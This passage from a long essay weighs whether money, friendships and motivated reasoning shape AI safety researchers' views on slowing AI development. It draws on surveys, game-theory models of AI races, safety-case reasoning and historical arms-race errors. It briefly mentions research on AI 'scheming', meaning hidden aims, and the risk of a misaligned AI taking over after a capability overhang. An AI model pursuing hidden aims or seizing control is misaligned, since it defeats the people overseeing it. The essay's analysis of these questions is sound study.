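Transformer gives two examples. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, hired John Sherman to lead its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down. In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The man arrested for it had reportedly posted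 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence, but people still linked the group to it.

These cases justify care over language and discipline, but they are a weaker argument against campaigning at all. Transformer points out that climate activists have warned of catastrophe for decades without provoking the violence one might expect.

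Campaigning could also affect the campaigner's own judgement. Someone who has publicly demanded a pause will find it awkward to learn that alignment is easier than they thought. In the 1959 experiment that Kunda described, people who had praised a boring task to someone else later rated it more highly. Researchers who want to keep an open mind therefore have a reason to avoid taking a public position, but publicly defending the alliance with AI companies could bias them just as much.

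### The price of working quietly

By 2026 some people thought restraint had been a serious mistake. Transformer argued that the AI safety community had spent years talking privately to researchers, executives and policymakers, and had left the public debate to industry lobbyists and populist politicians. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, had reported raising more than $75 million. A March protest in San Francisco against the AI race drew at most a couple of hundred people.

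The quiet approach began partly out of fear that publicity would set off a race to build superintelligence. The article concedes that this fear was reasonable. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a 2014 bestseller, brought the risk of extinction to a wide public and also helped inspire the founding of OpenAI.

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, still opposes building a popular movement. He told Transformer that the safety community's best assets are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and he worries that a badly run movement could ruin both. He also expects that a movement that tries to address everyone's concerns will end up dropping the issue of extinction. A 2025 poll by the research group Seismic gives this prediction some support, since extinction ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group.

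Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, would draw the opposite lesson from such a poll. If few voters put extinction first, people who do will need allies who care about jobs, surveillance or children. McCoy argues that Congress will deal with AI in some way, and that the groups that organise will shape the law.

An industry with so much money at stake would surely have hired lobbyists even if safety researchers had not left a "vacuum" by staying quiet, and a loud campaign in 2020 might have brought them sooner. But politicians who face well-funded lobbyists need some reason to resist them, such as pressure from voters, which private briefings don't create. The lobbying also weakens Alexander's argument that friendly companies might help write regulation, because that is harder to count on when AI executives are paying for their own campaign network.

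Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long regarded public persuasion as a distraction but now put much of their effort into it. Soares toured to promote their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and spoke at the March protest. In February the two men discussed AI with Senator Bernie Sanders at the institute's offices. Their bluntness did not stop Sanders from meeting them, but he was already a critic of powerful billionaires, so his interest is weak evidence of how other politicians would respond. Neither man works for an AI company, and a researcher who does would risk more by saying the same things.

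## Do employers, equity and friendships affect safety researchers' conclusions?

A safety researcher who publicly called for her own company to stop could lose her job, her shares and some of her friends. She therefore has a conflict of interest, a stake that an honest conclusion could harm. She might see the danger clearly and keep quiet, or the conflict might affect what she believes without her noticing, in the way Kunda described.

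### The ties

A company that employs safety researchers pays their salaries, usually gives them shares, and decides which of its models they can study. OpenAI's median technical salary is about five times the average doctoral stipend in computer science, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*.

Shares give a researcher a different interest than a salary does, because their value depends on the company's prospects and she keeps them after she leaves. A general slowdown would probably make them less valuable. But the rules Alexander imagined, which would let only three big companies research human-level AI, might make those companies' shares more valuable. A shareholder therefore has a reason to oppose a halt, but not every restriction.

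One critic within the AI safety community looked briefly at several grantmakers and reported financial conflicts of interest at Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Manifund, but none at the Long-Term Future Fund. The critic added that many safety researchers have worked at AI companies and could profit from faster progress. The critic also said that people who enjoy machine learning often conclude that machine learning is what safety needs.

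A financial tie does not determine how a fund spends its money. Tallinn's fund is on the critic's list, although restricting AI is one of Tallinn's priorities.

People in the field also know each other well. An article in Transformer describes funders and researchers who live and work in the same few buildings and often have close friends or partners at the leading AI companies. METR, which tests those companies' models, has a founder and several researchers who came from them, and it has also hired people from Coefficient Giving. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. The article's sources generally thought that people handled such ties in good faith. The article discloses that Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder.

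Friendships could make researchers too alarmed as well as too trusting. The article quotes a group of scientists who worry about research on "scheming", in which AI systems appear to pursue hidden aims. A small, overlapping set of authors wrote most of the papers that claim to find it, and people who already fear AI may read too much into ambiguous behaviour. A close-knit community could exaggerate the danger in general while judging the companies where members' friends work too leniently. That would fit Grace's description of people who feared extinction but did little to restrain those who might cause it.

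### Sincerity and bias

A safety researcher at Google DeepMind disputed the critic's suspicion that many people in AI safety don't really care about it. The researcher knew many safety staff at DeepMind and its rivals, and was confident that reducing extinction risk was one of their main motives. Arguments about that risk had often brought them into the field. They complained when their team's work drifted away from reducing it, and some gave up credit for work they thought would help. The researcher argued that anyone who only wanted to do enjoyable machine learning could do it in plenty of other places, and thought it more reasonable to doubt senior executives, whose incentives are messier.

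This testimony is useful because it comes from someone who sees these people at work, though that person is also their friend and colleague and has a similar job. It is good evidence against insincerity but weaker evidence against bias, since a person can care a great deal about a risk and still misjudge how to reduce it. The researcher also agreed that the conflicts of interest seemed real.

The critic later allowed that some people care about the risk but also want money or interesting work, and that they choose what they want and then find reasons why it makes AI safer. Others, in the critic's view, have no such motive and simply make mistakes. The critic thought it was hard for people to tell which of these they were doing themselves.

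This suspicion is easy to extend to anyone. Someone has accused theorists outside the companies of choosing alignment because ordinary machine learning was too competitive and a nonprofit offered them a pleasant research job. If every job in the field comes with a motive, having a motive can't show whose conclusions are wrong.

### What companies allow their staff to publish

An employer can distort a field's conclusions without changing what any employee believes. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched research papers for unflattering implications, and that they commented mostly on appearances rather than the quality of the work. Researchers learned to avoid projects they did not expect to get cleared. A former OpenAI researcher also said that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about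 its downsides.

Suppose a company's researchers finish twenty equally good studies, ten reassuring and ten worrying. If the company approves 90% of the reassuring ones and 45% of the worrying ones, it will publish nine reassuring studies and four or five worrying ones. About two-thirds of the published studies will be reassuring, although the evidence was evenly balanced. These would mislead even an outsider with no shares or friends at the company, unless she knew how the company had selected them.

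These accounts come from former employees of one company, and the approval rates are invented. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been relatively well insulated from commercial pressure, but that this would probably be harder now.

### Auditors and drug trials

Researchers have measured some effects of conflicts of interest in professions that have had them for much longer. Auditors, for example, check the accounts of the companies that pay them. In experiments by the psychologist Don Moore and his colleagues, people played the role of an auditor for one side in the sale of a fictional company. Their valuations favoured that side, even when they gave a private estimate and could earn money by being accurate. This suggests that they believed their own figures.

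As in the legal negotiations, the experimenters assigned the roles, so the result is good evidence that a tie can change a person's judgement. The mechanism plausibly applies to a safety researcher judging whether her employer is careful enough, since the evidence is ambiguous and one answer is more comfortable, but the size of the effect may be quite different. Her stake is much larger than anything in an experiment and lasts for years. However, she may have joined the company because she was worried about AI, whereas the participants had no earlier opinion about a fictional company.

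A Cochrane systematic review of medical research compared studies of drugs and medical devices sponsored by their manufacturers with studies that had other funding. The sponsored studies reported favourable results, and drew favourable conclusions, about 1.3 times as often. The usual measures of study quality did not explain the difference. Sponsors might influence results in ways those measures miss, for example by comparing a drug with a weak alternative, or they might mostly pay for trials of drugs that already look promising.

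Sponsored research still has some value when the ratio is 1.3. The following example assumes that half of all drugs work. The percentages in the first two rows are invented, but they make sponsored trials favourable 1.3 times as often overall as unsponsored trials.

| | Independent trial | Sponsored trial |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable if the drug works | 80% | 90% |
| Favourable if it does not | 20% | 40% |
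| Chance that the drug works after a favourable trial | 80% | 69% |
| Chance that it works after an unfavourable trial | 20% | 14% |

Sponsorship is a reason to give a trial's good results less weight and its bad results more. By the same reasoning, when safety researchers at an AI company say that the company is not ready for what it is building, their employment is a reason to take them more seriously, but only if the warning goes against the company's interest. Transformer argues that AI companies also use talk of catastrophe to present themselves as the responsible developers who must build the technology first, so some warnings may serve their interests.

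The drug evidence applies best to studies in which an AI company tests its own model and announces that it is safe, but nobody seems to have compared sponsored and independent results for such studies. Reviewers can make that comparison for drugs because many trials often test the same drug to answer the same question, whereas few outsiders can repeat a company's tests on an unreleased model. The evidence applies less well to a researcher's opinion about slowing down AI, because no trial could show that the opinion was wrong.

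### Arguing that one's own system is safe

The conflict is explicit in safety cases, a method of assessing AI systems that companies and regulators are considering. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a certain use. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, write that constructing one "is an example of motivated reasoning". They are concerned that even an honest developer building a case for its own system will try to demonstrate that the system is safe instead of finding out whether it is. In Kunda's terms, the developer has a directional goal.

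Suppose a company wants to show that a model can't help criminals break into computers. It has to choose test tasks that stand in for real attacks. If its staff choose unusually hard tasks, the model will fail them and look harmless, even if the staff report every result honestly. The model might have succeeded at easier tasks that would still be useful to a criminal.

Small errors of this kind add up. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case with seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the fragment, a developer needs to be about 99.3% confident in each component, because 0.993⁷ = 0.95. If wishful thinking has raised each of those figures by about two percentage points, from a true value of 97%, the real confidence in the fragment is only 0.97⁷ = 0.81. The developer would then believe the argument has a 5% chance of failing when the real chance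 is 19%. The calculation treats the components as independent, and a case with several separate arguments for the same conclusion would be less fragile.

Barrett and colleagues do not ask developers to stop being partial. They recommend that other people look for flaws in the argument, in this order:

1. The company chooses a team with varied expertise to build the case.
2. The team regularly attacks its own argument. It might imagine that the case has failed and ask why, or work through a checklist of common biases.
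3. The company appoints challengers from its own staff who had no part in building the case.
4. Outside reviewers, such as testing organisations, government agencies or independent researchers, do the same.

The team revises the case after each round of criticism and records any doubts it can't resolve. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a trial, where nobody expects the defence lawyer to be impartial, because a prosecutor argues the other side. In their example from missile defence, outside reviewers discovered that a system was vulnerable to an accidental launch. Someone involved in the review said they found the problem partly because they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

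A court also has a judge or jury with no stake in the verdict, whereas a safety case is usually judged by the company's own executives, who decide whether to release the system and may own more of the company's shares than anyone who wrote the case. Opposing biases cancel out only if both sides have similar skill, time and access. Employees who challenge a safety case have the access but share the company's interests. METR and similar groups are more independent, though their staff may be reviewing the work of former colleagues.

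Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate how likely various weaknesses were in a published safety case template by asking 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, each playing an expert. The resulting estimate was a 66% chance that evaluators under pressure would bias their choice of tasks. Repeating the exercise gave a similar figure, but this is weak evidence because copies of one model probably share the same mistakes. No one has counted how often evaluators do this.

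### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and his former employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have become his to keep. He told her that he no longer stood to gain from a rise in Anthropic's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI.

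Coxon had spent nearly all of his career on capabilities research. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a language model acquires its basic abilities, and moved to safety research only a week before he resigned, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. He had joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety.

His departure shows that the prospect of shares does not keep everyone at a company. It is weak evidence about people who have owned valuable shares for years, since he had little time to grow attached to the company or the money. It is also weak evidence of how common his views were among those who stayed.

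The day after Coxon resigned, Hubinger publicly agreed with him about the danger. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Hubinger as saying that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, and was "not clearly on track to". So working for Anthropic had not convinced him that the problem was under control, or stopped him from expressing doubt in public.

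The two men seem to have disagreed mainly about whether to keep working there. That decision depends partly on the race argument, which Coxon believes is why researchers carry on, according to Stanciuc. Coxon told Mills that there was sometimes "maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. If he is right, wanting to continue may have led some of his colleagues to exaggerate how reckless their rivals were. But he also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and people may have good reason to fear their rivals.

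A resignation like his can't show whether a company's money changes people's minds. Two hypothetical companies each start with 100 researchers, half of whom think their company should slow down. At the first, 20 of the worried researchers and 5 of the others resign, and nobody changes their mind. Of the 75 who remain, 30 are worried, or 40%. At the second, nobody resigns, but 10 worried researchers receive shares and gradually decide that the company is careful enough, which also leaves 40% worried.

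A survey would find the same fall from 50% to 40% at both companies, although the cause is a selection effect at the first and bias at the second. A real company could have both effects at once. One resignation shows that a worried person left, but not whether those who stayed are changing their minds. An observer would need to compare individual researchers' views before and after they received shares.

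Public resignations are also an unusual sample. Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views by the time Mills interviewed him. Researchers would have had no reason to announce that they had decided to wait two more months for their shares, or that they had carefully examined the same evidence and concluded that they should stay.

### Disclosure and recusal

Having people disclose their interests is the simplest remedy, but it can backfire, as Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore found in a 2005 experiment. People estimated the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance, with suggestions from advisers who had seen it up close. Some of the advisers earned more when the estimates were too high, and they exaggerated more when they had to disclose this. The people they advised discounted the suggestions somewhat, but not enough to offset the extra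 exaggeration.

For example, an adviser might add $2 to his honest estimate if he doesn't disclose his conflict of interest and $4 if he does. If the listener subtracts only $1 because of the disclosure, her error rises from $2 to $3. Advisers may exaggerate more after disclosing because they feel a warned listener can look after herself, or because they expect her to discount what they say.

The advisers knew which answer would pay them, and at least some of their exaggeration was probably deliberate. By contrast, a sincere safety researcher who discloses her shares at the top of an essay may not exaggerate any more than before, but she might feel that she has dealt with the problem and stop checking her own reasoning.

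Her readers have much the same problem as the people estimating the coins. They know she might be biased but not by how much, since no one has measured it. Some will ignore the warning, and others will use it as an excuse to dismiss a good argument.

Disclosure still helps people who study the field. The Cochrane reviewers could compare sponsored and independent trials only because they knew who had paid for each. If safety researchers routinely stated their shareholdings, somebody could eventually make a similar comparison. People might also avoid some conflicts if they knew they would have to disclose them.

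Recusal, or stepping aside from a decision in which one has a stake, removes the need to guess how large the bias is. A grantmaker can leave the room while colleagues discuss a friend's application. A researcher can't recuse herself from having an opinion about her employer, but she can sell her shares or let someone else decide whether to release a model.

Recusal can also remove many reviewers in a small field. If each member of a five-person grant panel has a 30% chance of a close tie to any given applicant, the chance that nobody has to step aside is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The panel would lose an average of 1.5 members per application, and they might be the ones who understand the work best.

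METR and the Alignment Research Center have reportedly avoided taking money from Coefficient Giving to limit conflicts of interest. One person in the field complained that the two groups then took a large share of other funders' money, which left everyone else more dependent on Coefficient Giving.

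## Could good reasons explain the same choices?

A researcher who owns shares in an AI company, has friends there and loves neural networks may still be right that slowing down AI is a bad idea. If the arguments for her view are strong enough, someone with none of those ties would have reached it too, so there is little need to cite bias to explain why she holds it.

### The race argument

Alexander gave the best-known argument in his 2022 post on Astral Codex Ten. He expected a campaign against AI companies to slow DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic most, because they took safety arguments seriously. The lead would then pass to companies just behind them that cared less about safety, such as Facebook and Salesforce. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to build it in 2044. He added a third possibility, that China builds it in 2048, because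 heavy American regulation might hold back both companies but would not affect China.

One advantage of the later dates is that safety researchers get more time. Suppose the risk of catastrophe in 2040 would be 20% with a careful developer and 30% with a careless one, and that research cuts the risk by a fixed fraction each year. Four more years offset the carelessness if that fraction is at least 9.6%. Alexander admitted that he had made up his dates and that the real gap might be thirty years, in which case 1.3% a year would be enough. But the extra research helps only if the careless developer uses it, and Alexander doubted that Facebook would.

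### Grace's game

Grace used simple games to ask whether AI development is really an arms race. In one, two players each decide whether to build a powerful AI, which costs one unit. A player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. But if anyone builds, there is a probability q of a catastrophe in which nobody takes anything and both players lose ten.

| Your average payoff | Rival builds | Rival does not |
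|---|---|---|
| You build | −1 − 10q | 9 − 20q |
| You do not | −10 | 0 |

A lone builder uses up one unit, then gains ten with probability 1 − q or loses ten with probability q, so the builder's expected payoff is −1 + 10(1 − q) − 10q = 9 − 20q. The other player loses ten whether the builder wins or a catastrophe occurs.

If the rival does not build, building pays when 9 − 20q > 0, so when q is below 0.45. If the rival does build, it pays when −1 − 10q > −10, so when q is below 0.9. This gives three cases:

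- Below 0.45, each player should build whatever the other does.
- Between 0.45 and 0.9, each should do the same as the other.
- Above 0.9, neither should ever build.

Only the lowest range is an arms race in the usual sense. In Grace's example of 50%, a side that builds the technology alone loses one unit on average, and it would do better not to build if its rival doesn't either. She concluded that it was far from obvious that AI developers were in a race.

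However, the middle range is less reassuring than it seems, because players rarely know what their rivals will do. If r is the probability that the rival builds, building is better when r > 2 − 0.9/q.

| Risk of catastrophe (q) | Build if the chance that the rival builds is above |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0% (always build) |
| 50% | 20% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 75% | 80% |
| 95% | never build |

With Grace's 50%, a player should build if they think there is even a one in four chance that the rival is building, so mild distrust is enough to start a race that neither side wants.

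Both players would still gain from a binding agreement at every level of risk. When q is 10%, each loses two units if both build and nothing if neither does. Even where the race argument is strongest, it is an argument against one player slowing down alone, and it gives both players a reason to want an agreement.

### What the game leaves out

Grace made up the payoffs, and she pointed out that human extinction is more than ten times as bad as the cost of some research. If a catastrophe is a loss of D units instead of ten, a lone builder gains only when q is below 9/(10 + D). That is about 8% when D is 100 and 0.9% when D is 1,000. The upper threshold stays at 0.9, because a rival who builds exposes everyone to the catastrophe whether or not you build too. So the worse extinction is, the more your decision depends on what you expect the rival to do.

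That result assumes that a second project adds no danger. If each project independently causes a catastrophe with probability q, the risk with two projects is 1 − (1 − q)². With D at 100, building is then the better choice when a rival is building only if q is below about 9%. For comparison, the median respondent in AI Impacts' latest survey put the risk from AI at 10%, though that figure was not for a single project.

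Both players in the game are also equally careful, which leaves out Alexander's main reason for wanting OpenAI to win. Grace tried to include such differences in a larger model, where each side divides its effort between safety and capabilities. In one example, an AI that nobody has aligned causes doom only 7% of the time, and the opponent has somewhat worse judgement and spends everything on capabilities. In her model you should then put all your effort into safety, though most people would expect racing to be the right response. This guarantees that you lose the race, but half of your safety work also benefits the opponent. She thought the model probably wasn't very good, and its answer depends heavily on that share, which would be zero if the opponent ignored your research.

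Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) treats the difference between rivals more directly. Carlsmith discloses that he works at Anthropic and says he is speaking only for himself. He imagines two countries that could build superintelligence. The risk of extinction is 50% if yours builds it first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if neither rushes. You should rush if your rival is rushing, but if your rival holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%.

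Whether that is worth it depends on how much you would dislike a future shaped by your rival. Suppose extinction is worth 0 and a future led by your own country is worth 100. Rushing is then worth 50 on average. Suppose also that if neither side rushes, they share a future worth the midpoint between one led by your country and one led by your rival. Holding back is then better as long as a future led by your rival is worth more than about 11. Somebody who considers Chinese leadership hardly better than extinction should rush. Grace's friends gave her a milder version of this reason, and she replied that any humans with access to vast intelligence probably have a similar chance of creating something good.

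Carlsmith compares this situation to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone, and each prefers the stag if he trusts the others to help. In this game, announcing that your rivals are bound to race can make them race. He adds that the comparison fails if one side doesn't believe in the danger, since that side will race whatever the other does.

### Two mistaken races

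Rivals may also not be racing at all. Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022) describes two occasions when brilliant people wrongly believed they were in one.

The physicist Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. In 1939 he and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to start an atomic programme, because they feared Germany would build a bomb first. But in June 1942 Hitler decided against a large programme. His advisers expected it to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the workers and materials for other weapons. Belfield thinks the American project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade.

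Daniel Ellsberg was an analyst at RAND, an American defence research institute, in the late 1950s. Secret estimates predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of missiles able to reach the United States. Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks on the problem, and he and a young colleague stayed out of RAND's generous pension scheme because they did not expect to live long enough to use it. In 1961 a new estimate put the number of Soviet missiles at four, and the United States had about forty at the time.

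Belfield advised AI researchers to make sure a race is real before joining it, to be wary of secrecy, and to remember that governments can't run such projects without scientists. Secrecy had helped the mistake about Soviet missiles persist, because officials sidelined doubters in the Army and Navy and then classified the corrected estimate above top secret.

Readers raised two good objections. One reader thought Belfield was judging with hindsight, since even a small chance that Hitler alone would have the bomb could justify building one. Another said he had picked cases that suited his lessons. Belfield does mention that American officials underestimated the Soviet Union, expecting it to need a decade to build an atomic bomb when it took four years. He replied that he had not tried to show which mistake is more common, and only wanted people to check. He also thought the physicists were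 arguably right to start, given what they knew. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), which discusses the same cases, says the physicists were "surely right" to have pressed for the project in 1942.

A false belief that one is in a race is therefore weak evidence of bias, but it is more suspicious when people carry on after learning the truth. Belfield writes that Rotblat was the only scientist who resigned from the Manhattan Project on learning that Germany had given up, and that the United States did not slow its missile programme after the new estimate.

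### Overhangs and careful developers

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah objected to Grace's essay on grounds that would matter even without a foreign rival. He argued that a pause creates an overhang, a stock of unused improvements that builds up because chips and algorithms keep getting better while nobody trains the most powerful models. When the pause ends, developers can make a large jump instead of several small steps. They would have less chance to learn from intermediate systems, and it would be easier for a misaligned AI to take over.

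The jump could be large. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months as algorithms improve. At that rate, a 23-fold improvement would build up during a three-year pause on training large models, not counting better chips. But algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers need a lot of computing power for their experiments.

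The danger also depends on how the pause ends. Carlsmith thinks it is misleading to imagine one long pause followed by the old race, and prefers rules that developers must satisfy again at each new level of capability. Such rules would release the improvements gradually, provided that governments could still enforce them when developers had the most to gain from breaking them. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, suggested that progress might only partly catch up with its old trend after a slowdown, in which case some of the delay would last.

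Paul Christiano made a related argument about a popular training method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers. He wrote that avoiding it would slow progress now but make later progress more abrupt. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, by the AI safety company Conjecture, replies that using up an overhang is itself capabilities progress. For several years, only a small circle of people knew that language models do better when asked to reason step by step. Once the trick became widely known, companies trained their models to do it, which made them significantly more capable.

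If overhangs are the main danger, making AI more powerful today would be safer. Someone who enjoys capabilities research would welcome that conclusion, so she should check it with particular care. It could still be correct if safety researchers learn much more from small steps than they would from extra years.

Shah's other objection was that efforts to slow AI tend to penalise careful developers. If the public demanded limits on companies that try to build human-level AI, those limits might bind companies that openly pursue it and employ safety teams, but miss one that dismissed the idea and said it was only making powerful tools. A law could avoid this by regulating how much computing power a company uses, whatever it calls its product. The objection is much stronger against voluntary restraint, which has no such remedy.

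Shah also gave the personal reason that his limited time was better spent on alignment techniques. That may well be true, but others can't conclude from it whether slowing down AI is a good idea.

### Could countries agree?

Alexander wrote that an agreement with China was possible but "sounds really hard". When he said this to people who work on AI policy, they asked whether it was harder than technical alignment, and he conceded, "Okay, fine, you win this one." His concession supports Grace's complaint that people judged coordination by a stricter standard than alignment.

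Grace saw an opportunity in the same difficulty. If only fear of China keeps the United States from restraining AI, China could propose that both slow down and expect the United States to accept. She also observed that many countries have held back from cloning people or altering their genes without any explicit agreement, although some might have gained an advantage by going ahead. But these technologies offer less money and military power than AI, and their benefits take a generation to appear.

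Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that a government could restrain companies within its own borders. He sees greater problems between countries:

- **Hidden research.** Inspectors can look for large data centres, but better algorithms need no special building. If the leaders stopped and algorithms kept improving at the estimated rate, a secret project with a tenth of their computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half.
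- **Permission to continue.** A national regulator can examine a company's secrets before it approves the next model. An international body would include people from rival countries, who might pass those secrets home.
- **Power.** Strict enforcement might put one country or coalition in control of AI, or the delay might help authoritarian countries catch up.

The estimate of eight months is uncertain, with a range of 5 to 14 months, so the project with a tenth of the computing power would need between 17 months and nearly four years.

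Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could prevent anyone from building a world-threatening system for at least a few years, but he doubts it could for decades. He thinks those few years would be the most valuable for safety research. Even after taking into account the people who would die during the delay, he expects that a wise and well-coordinated civilisation would delay superintelligence by several years. He supports serious efforts towards restraint, but rejects the view that safety researchers should abandon technical work for it.

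Carlsmith works at Anthropic, so he has an obvious interest in concluding that technical work should continue. But he also thinks it reasonable to ban AI companies from proceeding until a neutral third party certifies that they have met clear safety standards, which he says is far more than they have to do now. He concedes more to the critics of restraint than Grace did and still thinks restraint is worth pursuing, so the critics' objections may be serious but not decisive.

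### The norm against capabilities work

Many people who feared AI did hold back. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* (2023), a post on LessWrong, describes a strong norm in the field against doing capabilities research. Nate Soares had publicly asked people to stop such work, and in 2018 his institute decided to keep most of its new research secret by default. Others advised caution about publishing interpretability results, because understanding a model better may help people make it more powerful.

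The post's writer thought this withdrawal did more harm than good. If everyone who worries about AI leaves the leading companies, less careful people will build the first very powerful systems. Alignment researchers will have fewer jobs and worse access to the latest models. Governments may also stop listening, because they take warnings more seriously when eminent AI researchers make them.

The writer left readers to estimate the benefit. Suppose 200 of 10,000 capabilities researchers resign and nobody replaces them. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, it slows by 2%, and a system that would have taken ten years arrives about two and a half months late. Companies would hire replacements, so the delay would probably be shorter, although losing a few exceptional people could have a larger effect.

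Steven Byrnes replied that people should weigh each case separately. He said that someone who joins OpenAI to argue for safety should keep asking whether she is actually doing so, and whether her colleagues are changing her more than she is changing them. He also defended some secrecy, arguing that if an idea would make AI more powerful and others are bound to discover it eventually, a researcher loses little by keeping quiet until they do.

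Another reader disputed the point about credibility, arguing that people trust Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, two well-known AI researchers, partly because they don't work for the leading AI companies. The writer answered that both had become eminent by publishing AI research, which the norm discourages. Both the reader and the writer may be right, if publishing research builds a reputation early in a career and independence from the companies adds to people's trust later.

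The writer also accused supporters of restraint of bias, arguing that people fear making the danger worse more than they value reducing it, and that frightened people believe in uncertain harms more readily than in uncertain benefits. The writer did not expect alignment to be very hard, and so had less reason to worry about speeding up AI.

This norm counts against the idea that fascination with building minds drives the whole field, since people who followed it gave up work that many of them would have enjoyed. It is weaker evidence against the idea that researchers avoid conflict, because leaving a capabilities job upsets fewer people than campaigning against such work.

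### How much is left for bias?

Together these reasons make a respectable case against some ways of slowing AI, especially when one company or country acts alone. An unbiased person could accept them and choose technical research, which makes it much harder to infer bias from that choice.

But Grace complained that people had dismissed the option without examining it, and a good argument is an excuse only for those who had considered it. Some people had considered such arguments. Belfield cites academic work on AI races from 2013 and 2018, and Alexander published his post four months before Grace's essay. Others may have reasonably relied on colleagues who had studied the question. Shah stated his objections in reply to Grace, but he may have thought of them earlier, since people often don't write down their reasons until somebody disagrees.

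These reasons may not cover everything that people dismissed. Grace suggested, for example, that AI companies agree in advance on what would lead them to pause a line of research. Until they acted on it, such an agreement would give no rival a lead and create no overhang. It also would not require China's consent. Researchers who rejected this idea as quickly as they rejected a worldwide ban were probably not relying on the arguments above.

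A small doubt is also enough to justify a closer look. A week is about one two-thousandth of a forty-year career. If a week's reading has a 5% chance of changing a researcher's mind, and changing it would make the rest of her career just over 1% more useful, the reading is worth the week. But the same is true of many other neglected ideas, and she can't spend a week on all of them.

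## What do safety researchers say and sign when asked about slowing down?

Grace judged her colleagues' attitudes from conversations. Since then, researchers have answered surveys and signed public letters about slowing down AI, and many say they favour it. It is harder to tell whether they changed their minds or had always thought so.

### AE Studio's survey

In 2024, AE Studio, a for-profit company that does some alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. According to its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, more than 60% of them agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development."

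That is far more support than Grace's account of 2022 would suggest, but the statement combines two policies, slowing down and pausing. Someone who wants much slower AI development but thinks a pause would backfire can agree with it, and so can someone who wants everyone to stop immediately. The statement also doesn't specify who would slow down. A researcher persuaded by the race argument might support a worldwide agreement but oppose a halt by one careful company, so she could reasonably have answered either way.

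AE Studio recruited nearly all the researchers in its survey by posting on LessWrong, and donated $40 to an AI safety organisation for each eligible participant. About 80% of the sample had funding for their work, and 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. Most were under 30. One reader gave up on the survey because they found it too long, and suspected that most people who finished it were junior. AE Studio replied that it took about 15 minutes, and pointed to the share of respondents with funding.

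Seniority seems to affect support for slowing down. Someone who filtered AE Studio's published survey data found that about 55% of respondents who had published an alignment paper supported a pause or slowdown, compared with about 75% of those who had not.

The survey suggests that a large share of technical researchers supported slowing AI, but they may not have been a majority. Suppose the field had 500 technical researchers at the time, and 62% of the 125 who answered were in favour. If 46% of the other 375 were in favour, the field would be evenly split. That 16-point gap between respondents and non-respondents is quite possible, given the 20-point gap between published and unpublished respondents.

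The survey also can't show whether the people Grace had described changed their minds. Only about 40% of respondents had been involved in alignment for two years or more, and about a quarter had joined within the past year, after her essay appeared. Newcomers may have arrived with different views.

### Do researchers misjudge one another?

Pluralistic ignorance may explain why the subject of slowing AI ever seemed close to taboo even though so many researchers supported it. This happens when many members of a group privately hold a view that each wrongly thinks the others reject. In a 1993 study by Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller, Princeton students were less comfortable with drinking on campus than they believed the average student was. Over a semester, the men's attitudes moved toward what they mistakenly thought was normal, but the women's did not.

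Something similar could have happened in AI safety without anyone reasoning badly about AI. A researcher who privately favours a slowdown hears no colleagues mention it, concludes that they have rejected it, and keeps quiet. They hear nothing from her and conclude the same. If AI researchers resemble the Princeton men, some of them would eventually adopt the view they had wrongly attributed to everyone else.

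To show this, someone would have to compare what researchers think with what they believe their colleagues think. AE Studio made that comparison on several subjects by asking people for their own view and then for the community's. Respondents predicted their colleagues' favourite research directions well, but made mistakes elsewhere:

- Most did not expect human-level AI within five years, but thought that their colleagues did.
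- They were more hopeful about making significant progress on alignment before such AI arrives than they predicted.
- They generally thought alignment research could be worth doing even if it might advance capabilities, but expected their colleagues to see the two as incompatible.

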